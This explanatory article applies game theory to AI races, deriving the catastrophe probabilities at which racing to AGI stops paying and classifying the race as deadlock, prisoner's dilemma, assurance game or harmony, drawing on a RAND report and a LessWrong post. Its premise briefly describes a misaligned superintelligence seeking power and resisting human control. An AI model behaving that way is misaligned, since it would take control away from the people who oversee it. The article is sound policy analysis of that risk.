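# How likely must AI catastrophe be before racing stops paying? Cutoff probabilities in two-player AI race games

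## The games that a race between two sides can be

An AI race is a competition in which rivals, usually states or companies, hurry to build advanced artificial intelligence before anyone else does. They usually aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The side that builds it first may gain markets, political influence and possibly military dominance, but a developer in a hurry puts less effort into making the system safe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can be used to work out when racing is worth the loss of safety. The answer depends largely on how likely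 it is that an AI built in a race would ruin everyone.

### Why the catastrophe would strike both sides

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an AI system as aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, which is a nuisance if the system is weak. A system more capable than its makers could do far worse, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and a system that seeks them has a reason to resist human control. The fear is that people would permanently lose control of their future or die out.

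In this story, the damage could spread beyond the country that built the system. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat catastrophe as harming both countries even if only one of them cut corners. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also assumes that the first superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can defeat any later one or prevent its creation. If so, a careful side that comes second cannot repair a reckless winner's mistake. Abraham and colleagues allow that the harm may not be perfectly symmetric, since one country might be better than its rival at pushing the risk onto others.

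Deliberate misuse is different because only the loser suffers when a rival keeps control of its AI and uses it to dominate the world. That harm therefore belongs in the payoff for losing the race.

### The payoff table

Suppose there are two sides, A and B. Each chooses either to race or to hold back, without knowing what the other has chosen. Holding back can mean not building at all, as in the LessWrong post, or building at a slower and safer pace, as in the RAND model, where one of the two countries is certain to reach AGI in the end. Two choices on each side make four outcomes:

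| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

The first entry in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. R is the "reward" for mutual restraint, T the "temptation" to race alone, S the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone, and P the "punishment" when both race. Four letters are enough if both sides value the outcomes the same way.

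All four cells matter in deciding whether to race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes part of a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared three cases. If only Britain built a line, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. He concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis noted, the writer never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is R, so he could not compare it with T.

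Since nobody knows in advance how a race will turn out, each letter has to stand for an expected value. To find one, multiply the worth of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Say that a side values winning safely at +100, losing to a rival whose AI is safe at −60, catastrophe for both at −900, and mutual restraint at 0. Say also that it puts the probability of catastrophe from a raced AI at 5%. If it races alone, and so is sure to finish first, it expects

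T = 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50.

The side that held back while its rival raced expects

S = 0.95 × (−60) − 0.05 × 900 = −102.

A catastrophe takes 45 points from each player. If only one player races, it still does better than its rival unless catastrophe is certain, because winning is worth more than losing and the loss from catastrophe is the same for both.

### Best replies, dominance and equilibrium

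A side's best reply is the choice that serves it best against a particular move by its rival. A compares R with T to find its best reply to restraint, and S with P to find its best reply to racing. If the same choice is better in both comparisons, it is dominant, and A can make it without guessing what B will do.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Both sides may still prefer another cell of the table, which they can reach only by changing their choices together.

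In a game played only once, the order of the payoffs matters but their size does not, as Oye (1985) explains in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states cooperate with no government above them. A rise in the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 2% lowers T, S and P, but the game stays the same unless two payoffs change places. One game therefore turns into another only at certain cutoff probabilities, and a change in belief that doesn't cross a cutoff makes no difference to what a rational player does.

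### Five games

In a deadlock, the ranking from best to worst is T, P, R, S. Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a short teaching page, gives an example:

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is dominant, so both sides race, and each gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get if both held back. Two countries that both prefer mutual arming to mutual disarmament are in this position, and no arms-control treaty can make both better off.

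Swap P and R and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, with the ranking T, R, P, S. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name, after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other although both would be better off if both kept silent. The LessWrong post illustrates it with the building of nuclear weapons. A bomb programme costs 1. A side that gets the bomb alone takes 2 from its rival, and if both get it they are left in a standoff with the bill to pay:

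| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Racing is again dominant, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. This time each side gets −1, when both would have got 0 by holding back. Promising each other to hold back does not help by itself, because a side that believes the other's promise gains by breaking its own.

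The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, has the ranking R, T, P, S. The older name comes from a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit. The LessWrong post finds the same structure in the firing of nuclear weapons, as opposed to the building of them. Each side can retaliate after an attack, but striking first weakens the enemy's retaliation somewhat. "Racing" here means striking:

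| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Against a peaceful rival, striking brings −2 and restraint brings 0. Against a rival who strikes, striking brings −4 and restraint brings −5. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both strike. Both players prefer the peaceful one, so it is puzzling that they could miss it. Jervis explains this with the stag hunt, where a hunter may doubt whether the others understand the situation, can control themselves when a rabbit runs past, or trust one another. Voicing the doubt makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to suspect him.

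Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The ranking is T, R, S, P, and a collision is the worst result for both:

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each side wants to race if the other gives way and to give way if the other races. In each of the two equilibria, one side races and the other gives way, and the sides disagree about which equilibrium is better. An AI race could look like this if the danger from one racer were tolerable but a second racer made catastrophe much more likely.

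That leaves harmony, in which R beats T and S beats P:

| Harmony | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

Holding back is the dominant strategy. A side is worse off if its rival races, but it still holds back, because racing too would lower its payoff from −2 to −3.

### Deadlock is not a race that nobody wants

In international relations, "deadlock" means that the sides prefer to race, not that they are stuck and neither moves, as in everyday speech. Oye applies the word even when only one side prefers the race, since that is enough to rule out any deal that benefits both. His example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. The situation in which neither side wants to race is called harmony. His example is believers in free trade, who think their country gains from open markets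 whatever other countries do.

Oye's formal test for harmony differs from the one above. He asks whether each side would rather hold back alone than race alone, that is, whether S is above T. This test can go wrong because no player ever chooses between S and T, which lie in opposite corners of the table. The players' choices depend on how R compares with T and how S compares with P. In the harmony table just given, T is −1 and S is −2, so the game fails Oye's test even though holding back is the best reply to whatever the other side does. The difference is serious for AI because, when a catastrophe falls equally on both sides, T stays above S until catastrophe is certain, so the game would practically never count as harmony under Oye's test.

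### Why the label matters

Scholars of the Cold War questioned whether an arms race was always a prisoner's dilemma. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines whether unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation could calm arms races that arose from different patterns of preference. *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?* (Lichbach, 1990) considers the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock and the stag hunt. Oye reports the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that an observer who sees conflict should first suspect deadlock, and only then ask why the parties missed a bargain that would have helped them both.

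The prisoner's dilemma has been the usual starting point in the debate about AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-round version between the United States and China, in which both sides sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a post from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, finds essentially the same argument among critics of a moratorium on superintelligence.

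Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in 2024, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could secretly start a crash programme and gain a decisive edge, and he thought no arrangement could survive that temptation. His reasoning fits a prisoner's dilemma, though he does not use the term there. He dreads a neck-and-neck race, which he thinks could bring the world close to destroying itself, so he is not describing a deadlock. But he expects each side to break any agreement, both from ambition and from fear that the other will do it first.

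*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that a large enough risk of catastrophe removes the temptation to race while a rival holds back. A country gains nothing by racing ahead if it believes its own crash programme could well kill its citizens. The remaining problem is trust, and the hard part of a treaty is verification.

The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that learns from inspectors that its rival is complying still gains by cheating, so a treaty also needs penalties heavy enough to outweigh T. Aschenbrenner has little faith in such a treaty between close rivals, and wants the United States and its allies to build a commanding lead and then offer terms. In an assurance game, inspectors may be nearly all that a treaty needs. Abraham and colleagues' model can produce either game, depending on whether the expected gain from getting ahead is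 larger or smaller than the shared harm from haste. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of that gain and harm, and people who agree on the reasoning can still disagree about which game the race is.

### Two questions

A side is better off if its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself. Given that, we can classify any case by whether a side is better off racing when its rival holds back and whether it is better off racing when its rival races.

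| | It pays if the rival races | It does not pay if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays if the rival holds back** | Deadlock or prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **It does not pay if the rival holds back** | Assurance game | Harmony |

The two questions correspond to Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive incentives to defect. The first is about what a side could gain from a restrained rival, and the second is about what it could lose to a rival that races. Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma share a cell because the players behave identically in both. They differ only in whether P exceeds R, which determines whether the two sides have anything to negotiate about. The answer to each question can change as the probability of catastrophe rises, and the two answers need not change at the same probability.

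## Finding the probability at which racing against a restrained rival stops paying

A side that is sure its rival will hold back compares R, its payoff for holding back too, with T, its payoff for racing alone. T falls as the probability of catastrophe rises, and the assurance cutoff, q1, is the probability at which T equals R. Above q1, a side that trusts its rival to hold back no longer wants to race. The value of q1 depends on what "holding back" means, because the gain from breaking a promise to stop building AI differs from the gain from breaking a promise to build it more slowly.

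### A model in which restraint means a halt

Vaughn Papenhausen's *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses a very simple model in which each side either builds a superintelligence or does not. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets there first, and if both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. Whoever gets there first loses control of its AI with probability q, and the catastrophe strikes both sides. Otherwise, it wins and its rival loses.

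In this model, a race between two sides is no more dangerous than one side racing alone, because only the first superintelligence counts. If each side's AI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is still 5%. It would be 9.75% if both AIs could cause a catastrophe independently.

Papenhausen also makes winning exactly as good as losing is bad, on the grounds that the winner uses its AI to take something from the loser. The running example drops that rule, with W = 100 for winning, L = 60 for losing and D = 900 for catastrophe. The four payoffs are then

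R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − qD

S = −(1 − q)L − qD

P = (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD

When both sides race and the AI is safe, each side is equally likely to get W or −L, so it gets (W − L)/2 on average. In a catastrophe, each side loses D, whichever side caused it.

P also lies exactly halfway between T and S, because each side in a two-way race is equally likely to end up where a lone racer would or where a lone holdout would. T is above S unless catastrophe is certain, so P is above S too, and in this model racing is the better reply to a rival that races. This rules out chicken and harmony for any q below 100%, leaving deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Which of the three applies depends only on whether T and P are above or below R.

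### Where the lone racer breaks even

A lone racer breaks even when its expected prize equals its expected share of the catastrophe:

(1 − q)W = qD

Multiplying out the left side gives W − qW = qD. Collecting the terms that contain q gives W = q(W + D), and dividing gives the cutoff:

q1 = W / (W + D)

In the running example, the cutoff is 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%. At 9% the lone racer expects 91 − 81 = 10, so it still gains by racing against a rival who holds back. At 11% it expects 89 − 99 = −10. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by 10, 1 because the prize becomes less likely and 9 because the catastrophe becomes more likely.

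The same result is simpler when written as odds. At the cutoff, q/(1 − q) = W/D, so the odds of catastrophe against success are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A side therefore only has to estimate the ratio of the loss from catastrophe to the gain from winning, without deciding what a "point" is worth in money or lives. A ratio of 9 gives a cutoff of 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives a cutoff of 1%.

### Where mutual racing becomes worse than mutual restraint

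The deadlock cutoff, q0, is the probability at which P falls to the level of R. Setting P to zero gives

(1 − q)(W − L)/2 = qD

and the same steps as before lead to

q0 = (W − L) / (W − L + 2D)

With the running numbers, q0 is 40 / (40 + 1,800), or about 2.2%. It is much lower than q1 because a side in a two-way race has only half a chance of the prize but bears the whole risk of catastrophe, which is why D appears twice. That side may also lose, which subtracts L from the value of racing. q0 can never be above q1, because P is always below T and so reaches zero at a lower probability of catastrophe.

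The formula gives a positive number only if W is larger than L. If losing is at least as bad as winning is good, two evenly matched sides gain nothing on average from racing each other, even if the AI is perfectly safe. There is then no deadlock at any probability, and any risk makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. This is the case in Papenhausen's main model, where W equals L. In a footnote, Papenhausen lets the two differ, finds that deadlock appears at low probabilities when losing is less bad than winning is good, and comments that nothing much of interest happens.

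That is fair for q1, which stays where it was. But deadlock matters a good deal to a diplomat, because it leaves nothing to negotiate. W could well exceed L, too, because an AI that cures diseases creates something new besides moving wealth from one country to another. A commenter under the post added that a winning rival is unlikely to wipe out the loser, and that much of what the loser values would survive if the two sides share many values.

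### The running example at three probabilities

The two cutoffs divide the values of q into three ranges, each with a different game: below 2.2%, from 2.2% to 10%, and above 10%. At 1%, in the lowest range, a player who races alone expects 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 900 = 90, and a player who holds back while the other races expects −59.4 − 9 = −68.4. If both race, each expects 0.99 × 20 − 9 = 10.8.

| q = 1% (deadlock) | B holds back | B races |
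|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −68.4, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, −68.4 | 10.8, 10.8 |

Racing is dominant, and both sides are glad that it is. Each expects 10.8 from the race and would get nothing from a halt.

At 5%, T and S are the 50 and −102 already worked out, and P is 0.95 × 20 − 45 = −26:

| q = 5% (prisoner's dilemma) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −102, 50 |
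| **A races** | 50, −102 | −26, −26 |

Both sides still race, but the race now leaves each of them 26 points worse off, and both would sign an agreement to stop if they thought it would hold. The 50 in the table is what a side gains by breaking such an agreement while the other keeps it, so the agreement would need a penalty of that size. The required penalty shrinks as the risk grows. At 9%, slightly more than 10 points would be enough, and above 10% the agreement needs none.

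At 20% the catastrophe costs each side 180 points on average:

| q = 20% (assurance game) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −228, −100 |
| **A races** | −100, −228 | −164, −164 |

Now a side that is sure its rival will hold back loses 100 by racing, so both can hold back without either wanting to cheat. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however, because a side that expects its rival to race gets −164 if it races too and −228 if it doesn't. The assurance game is easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma, but at these numbers being stuck in mutual racing is much worse, because each side would lose 164 points, compared with 26 at 5%.

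The assumption that two racers face the same q as one does not affect q1, because the choice between R and T involves only one racer. If a contested race were hastier and so more dangerous than a solitary one, P would fall further and the deadlock would end at a lower probability, but q1 would stay at 10%.

### Why the cost of losing drops out

L appears in the formula for q0 but not in the one for q1. A side facing a restrained rival compares R, where nobody builds the AI, with T, where it builds the AI alone, and it cannot lose the race in either case. The chance of winning a two-way race drops out for the same reason, as Papenhausen points out. Even a side that believed it would certainly lose a two-way race would have the same q1.

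Fear of losing gives a side no reason to race against a rival it is sure will hold back, though people often argue for racing by describing how terrible it would be to live under a rival's superintelligence. Suppose it would be as bad as extinction, so that L is 900 instead of 60. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, a lone racer still expects −100, and q1 is still 10%. The payoffs change only when the rival races. A side that holds back then expects −900, and two sides that both race expect −500 each. Fear of losing therefore makes it far more important to know what the rival is doing.

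In Papenhausen's version, however, W and L are equal. If the prize is what the winner takes from the loser, losing cannot get worse without winning getting better. If L is 900, W is also 900, so q1 rises to 900/1,800, or 50%. This rule fits a contest between two rivals who each want to dominate the other. It fits less well if a government dreads being dominated but has little wish to dominate anyone, since its L would then be large and its W modest. Many arguments that appear to be about how bad losing is may really be about W.

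### The objection that the risk must exceed 50%

In a 2026 tweet quoted by Papenhausen, Hunter Ash argues that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash describes himself as about as far from the AI safety camp as anyone can be, but he accepts its assumptions for the sake of argument.

Ash compares AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its arsenal deters an attack because the attacker would lose its own cities in return. Ash thinks this kind of deterrence can't work with AGI, since on the safety camp's view building it is the same as using it. A side that has kept its promise not to build AGI therefore has nothing to retaliate with. If its rival secretly builds a reasonably well-aligned system and switches it on, the rival wins before anyone can respond. Ash concludes that nobody can leave the race,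 and he also doubts that anyone could enforce a treaty.

Papenhausen answers that a side may have a reason to hold back even without the threat of retaliation, because its own machine could endanger it. During the atomic bomb project, some people feared that a test explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Calculations showed that the chance was small. Had it been large, the United States would have had a reason not to test a bomb even if no other country had one. The safety camp sees a similar danger in superintelligence, and Ash's own premise that building and firing are one act makes the comparison closer.

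The cutoff, W/(W + D), equals 50% only if D equals W, meaning that catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. For a cutoff of 60%, winning would have to be one and a half times as good as catastrophe is bad, and for 75%, three times as good. Papenhausen considers it conservative to assume that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, because catastrophe means the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. Papenhausen finds even a ratio of ninety-nine to one plausible.

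One commenter questioned those ratios, observing that someone who counts the resources of the whole reachable universe as the prize might put W as high as D or higher. The commenter also gave a more down-to-earth example, in which an aging leader might live much longer if superintelligence were built soon. Papenhausen replied that government leaders are not taking life extension into account, but that the heads of AI companies very well might be. If so, a company's chief executive could have a higher q1 than the president of the country where the company is based, even if they agreed about the danger.

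The reply addresses only part of Ash's worry. He imagines a side that holds back while its rival builds in secret. That side has to compare S with P, and racing is better for it at every probability below 100%. At 60%, for instance, holding back gives −564 and racing gives −532. Ash's threshold is therefore too high for a side that is sure its rival will hold back, since 10% is enough to justify restraint in the running example, but too low for a side that expects its rival to cheat, since no probability short of certainty would make holding back the better choice in this model.

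The rival decides whether to cheat using its own estimate of q and its own values for W and D. A government that puts the risk at 20% would not want to cheat, but if its rival has the same values and puts the risk at 3%, the rival expects to gain 97 − 27 = 70 by cheating. The halt can hold without penalties only if each government's estimate of q is above its own cutoff.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) reached a similar conclusion from different premises. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival, the assumptions that usually justify a race. They argue that on those assumptions a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the United States and its rivals face a trust dilemma (another name for the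 assurance game) and that cooperation is the better strategy. In the model, a risk of war would lower T and therefore q1.

### A model in which restraint means going slower

Few governments have offered to stop building AI altogether, so the alternative to a race may be a slower, more careful contest that somebody still wins. Abraham and colleagues model this situation for RAND. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk.

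In the model, A is the payoff for getting there first and B is the payoff for coming second. (A and B are not the two sides in the tables above.) If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still gets there first with probability x, which is between zero and one half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose c, the expected damage from a catastrophe.

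A country that expects its rival to go at the baseline pace compares

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

with

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)A − (0.5 − x)B − c, so acceleration pays as long as

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the gain in the chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth compared with coming second. While this product is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once c is larger, neither country wants to break away from the baseline pace if the other keeps to it. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ranked as in the assurance game.

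They leave the quantities as letters, but the running example can supply numbers. Let A be 100 and B be −60, and let the careful country have a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. Abraham and colleagues actually take B to be positive, because a country that comes second can still adopt what the first one built, but only the gap between A and B enters the condition, and here the gap is 160. Let the shared cost be c = 900q. The payoffs are then

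| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pace** | 20, 20 | −28 − c, 68 − c |
| **Accelerated pace** | 68 − c, −28 − c | 20 − c, 20 − c |

Accelerating against a careful rival stops being worthwhile when 0.3 × 160 = 900q, which gives q = 48/900, or about 5.3%. At 5%, the accelerating country expects 68 − 45 = 23, more than the 20 it would get from a careful contest. At 6%, it expects 14.

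This is about half the cutoff in the model of a halt, although the values of winning, losing and catastrophe are the same. In the slower contest, each country already has a 50% chance of the prize if it keeps the agreement, and cheating raises that only to 80%. Breaking a halt raises it from 0% to 100%. At a catastrophe probability of 7%, which lies between the two cutoffs, a country that breaks a halt expects 93 − 63 = 30, compared with nothing if it complies, so it has an incentive to cheat. A country that breaks an agreement to go slowly expects 68 − 63 = 5 and gives up the 20 it would have expected from keeping the agreement, so it does better to comply. With these numbers, a promise to go slower is easier to keep than a promise to stop.

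The slower contest also has no deadlock. If both countries accelerate, each still has an even chance of winning, as at the baseline pace, but each also loses c. Mutual acceleration is therefore worse than mutual care by c, however small c is. In the model of a halt, two sides facing a risk below 2.2% prefer the race because it produces the AI and its benefits, whereas in the slower contest they get the AI either way.

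### Why the cost of losing comes back

L dropped out of the first model because a country could not lose if both sides held back. In this model, two careful countries each have a 50% chance of coming second, and a country that accelerates against a careful rival cuts its own chance to 20%. Accelerating therefore shifts 30 percentage points of probability from losing to winning, and the payoffs of those two outcomes differ by W + L.

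If losing costs 300 instead of 60, the gap is 400 and the cutoff is 0.3 × 400/900, or about 13.3%. In the halt model, the cutoff stays at 10%. The two cutoffs are equal when losing costs 200. If a government puts the cost of losing above 200, it is harder to hold to a slow contest than to a halt, which reverses the comparison in the previous paragraphs. Aschenbrenner's worry that being months behind could mean being permanently left behind therefore matters much more in this model than in the first, if the slower contest is the realistic alternative to a race.

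The cutoff also depends heavily on x, the chance that the careful country wins anyway. If haste guaranteed victory, x would be 0 and the cutoff would be 8.9%. If haste only raised a country's chances from 50% to 60%, x would be 0.4 and the cutoff would be 1.8%. Abraham and colleagues suggest that haste could help this little if a hasty programme caused minor accidents and the public backlash stalled it. They also say that the country in second place may benefit from the leader's efforts, which would narrow the gap between A and B. If coming second were as good as coming first, no risk would be worth taking for the lead.

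### What goes into the shared cost

The 5.3% cutoff depends slightly on how the model counts c. Abraham and colleagues subtract c from the payoffs, as if a country could enjoy the prize and also suffer the catastrophe. In the first model, the catastrophe replaces the prize. Doing the same here changes the lone accelerator's payoff to 68(1 − q) − 900q and lowers the cutoff to about 5.0%.

A more important assumption is that both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, the accelerating country should count this loss only in the 80% of cases in which it wins. The condition becomes 48 = 0.8 × 900q, and the cutoff rises to about 6.7%.

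Besides misalignment, Abraham and colleagues include in c instability between great powers and the misuse of models to make weapons of mass destruction. Suppose that these add 18 points to the shared cost whatever the risk of misalignment. The cutoff for misalignment alone would then be (48 − 18)/900, or 3.3%. A government that worries about several dangers would therefore stop racing at a lower level of each.

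Finally, c covers only the risk that haste adds. Abraham and colleagues describe the baseline AGI as carrying lower risks, but they leave those risks out of their table. If careful development could also end in catastrophe, both R and T include that chance, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A country therefore has to compare 5.3% with the difference between the probability of catastrophe from a raced AGI and from a careful one. For someone who puts these at 20% and 16%, the difference is 4 points, which is below the cutoff, so the choice of pace is still a prisoner's dilemma. If offered a halt, the same person would compare the full 20% with a cutoff of 10% and would not want to cheat.

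## Finding the probability at which racing stops paying against a racing rival

A side that expects its rival to race compares S, its payoff for holding back alone, with P, its payoff when both race. The harmony cutoff, q2, is the probability of catastrophe at which P falls to S, so that racing is no longer the better choice even against a racing rival. In the model of a halt used so far, q2 is 100% because of an assumption about how much danger a second racer adds, and it drops sharply when that assumption changes.

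### Why shared risk cancels

Subtracting S from P gives

P − S = (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD + (1 − q)L + qD

The two qD terms cancel, which leaves

P − S = (1 − q)(W + L)/2

In the running example, when the rival races, racing beats holding back by 80(1 − q) points. That is 76 points at a 5% chance of catastrophe, 64 at 20% and 8 at 90%. The advantage reaches zero only at 100%, where a side gets −900 whether it races or holds back.

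D cancels, however large it is, because holding back does not make the rival's AI safer. The rival will build it anyway, and in this model only the first superintelligence can cause a catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe is q whether one side races or both do. If the AI turns out to be safe, racing gives a side an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss, a gain of half of W + L.

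The RAND model of a slower contest gives the same result. Against an accelerating rival, a country that also accelerates expects 0.5A + 0.5B − c, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace expects xA + (1 − x)B − c. Accelerating is therefore better by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The shared cost c cancels because one accelerating country is enough to impose all of it. With the numbers used earlier, accelerating is better by 48 points at every level of risk. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues find harmony possible only if the country that keeps to the baseline pace is more likely to finish first than the one that accelerates, which they consider unrealistic. Their algebra also allows harmony if the prize for finishing second exceeds the prize for finishing first, provided that accelerating still makes a country more likely to finish first.

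Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". In his model, whichever side deploys AGI first bears a deployment cost and collects the prize if the system is aligned. If it is misaligned, both sides suffer the same ruin. When the winner takes everything, leading is better than following if the prize exceeds the deployment cost divided by the chance of alignment. With a deployment cost of 10 and an 80% chance of alignment, the threshold is 12.5, whether the loss from ruin is 900 or 9 million.

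Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that waits survives. Ruin then counts only against striking, so a larger ruin raises the threshold. If a first strike has an 80% chance of disarming the enemy, the same cost of 10 and a ruin of 900 give a threshold of (10 + 180)/0.8, or 237.5. Tan concludes that the size of the disaster cannot deter an AI race already under way, and that rivals may deploy even when each expects to lose by it. This assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, as Tan acknowledges when he compares his model with RAND's. If the rival would also wait, R should be compared with T, and D counts in full.

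### Why high risk is not enough

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself give a side reason to stop while its rival keeps racing, though people often assume it does. In the model of a halt, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% would gain 440 points from an agreement to stop but lose 40 by stopping on its own. Stopping alone benefits a side only if it lowers the risk, or if the burden of racing outweighs the value of a better chance of winning.

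Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates the point with two neighbours who rent halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, one candle on either side burns all of it down, so a person living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbour is already lighting candles, a tenant who gives them up loses the pleasure and still faces the danger. Conitzer finds this situation odd and suggests that habit could explain it. The neighbours got used to lighting tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to continue when only large ones are for sale.

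The opposite mistake is to think that racing must be worthwhile because others are racing. Grace's (2026) *AI as a Trojan horse race* imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, though the horses may be full of soldiers. It asks whether other cities doing this is enough reason to want the biggest horse in your own town square. The answer depends on which cities the soldiers would attack. If soldiers from any horse would sack every city, the danger cancels out, as in the flammable house. If each horse mainly threatens the city that takes it in, a city that leaves its horse outside is safer.

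Even a small cost of racing creates a harmony region, but only at very high probabilities of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a "suicide race" in which building costs 1 and any building destroys both players' stakes of 10. Against a builder, a player gets −10 by holding back and −11 by building too, so neither player wants to build. In a milder version, building brings only a 50% chance of destruction, and if destruction is avoided, a lone builder takes the other player's 10. Holding back against a builder still gives −10, but building too gives −6, so the game is an assurance game. With the same payoffs, harmony returns when the chance of destruction exceeds 90%. In the running example, a racing cost of 4 points would put the harmony cutoff at 95%, which matters only to someone nearly certain of catastrophe.

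### Letting the loser's AI cause a catastrophe

A more important change to the model of a halt, which its author suggested in reply to a reader, is to let the AI of the side that comes second cause a catastrophe too. Let r be the chance that it does so if it is misaligned and the winner's AI is safe. Setting r to 0 restores the original model.

When both sides race, they avoid catastrophe only if the winner's AI is safe, which has probability 1 − q, and the loser's AI then does no catastrophic harm, which has probability 1 − qr. The payoff for mutual racing becomes

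P = (1 − q)(1 − qr)(W − L)/2 − [1 − (1 − q)(1 − qr)]D

R, T and S stay as they were, because none of them involves two racers. Subtracting S from the new P and taking out the common factor gives

P − S = (1 − q)[(W + L)/2 − qr(D + (W − L)/2)]

Inside the square brackets, the first term is what a side gains by entering the race. The second is the chance that its entry leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, multiplied by what would be lost. Setting the bracket to zero gives the harmony cutoff:

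q2 = (W + L) / (r(2D + W − L))

The formula works only if D is larger than L. If losing to the rival is as bad as catastrophe or worse, q2 is at least 100% for every r, so a side never prefers to hold back against a racer. A government that believes life under a rival's superintelligence would be no better than extinction therefore has no harmony cutoff.

In the running example, q2 is 160/(1,840r), or about 8.7% divided by r. The 8.7% is 80/920, where 80 is the number of points a side gains by entering the race and 920 is the number it loses in an extra catastrophe (the 900, plus the 20 it would have expected from a safe two-way race). Entering is no longer worthwhile when qr, the extra risk, exceeds 8.7%. If r is below 8.7%, qr can't reach that level because q is at most 1, so there is no harmony region.

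With r = 0.5, the harmony cutoff is about 17.4%. Checking one probability from each region confirms the order of the games. R is 0 throughout.

| q, with r = 0.5 | T (races alone) | P (both race) | S (holds back alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 6.2 | −68.4 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 50 | −47.9 | −102 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −50 | −176.7 | −186 | Assurance game |
| 20% | −100 | −237.6 | −228 | Harmony |

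At 15%, a side that expects its rival to race still loses about 9 points less by racing too. At 20%, racing costs it almost 10 points more than holding back:

| q = 20%, r = 0.5 (harmony) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −228, −100 |
| **A races** | −100, −228 | −237.6, −237.6 |

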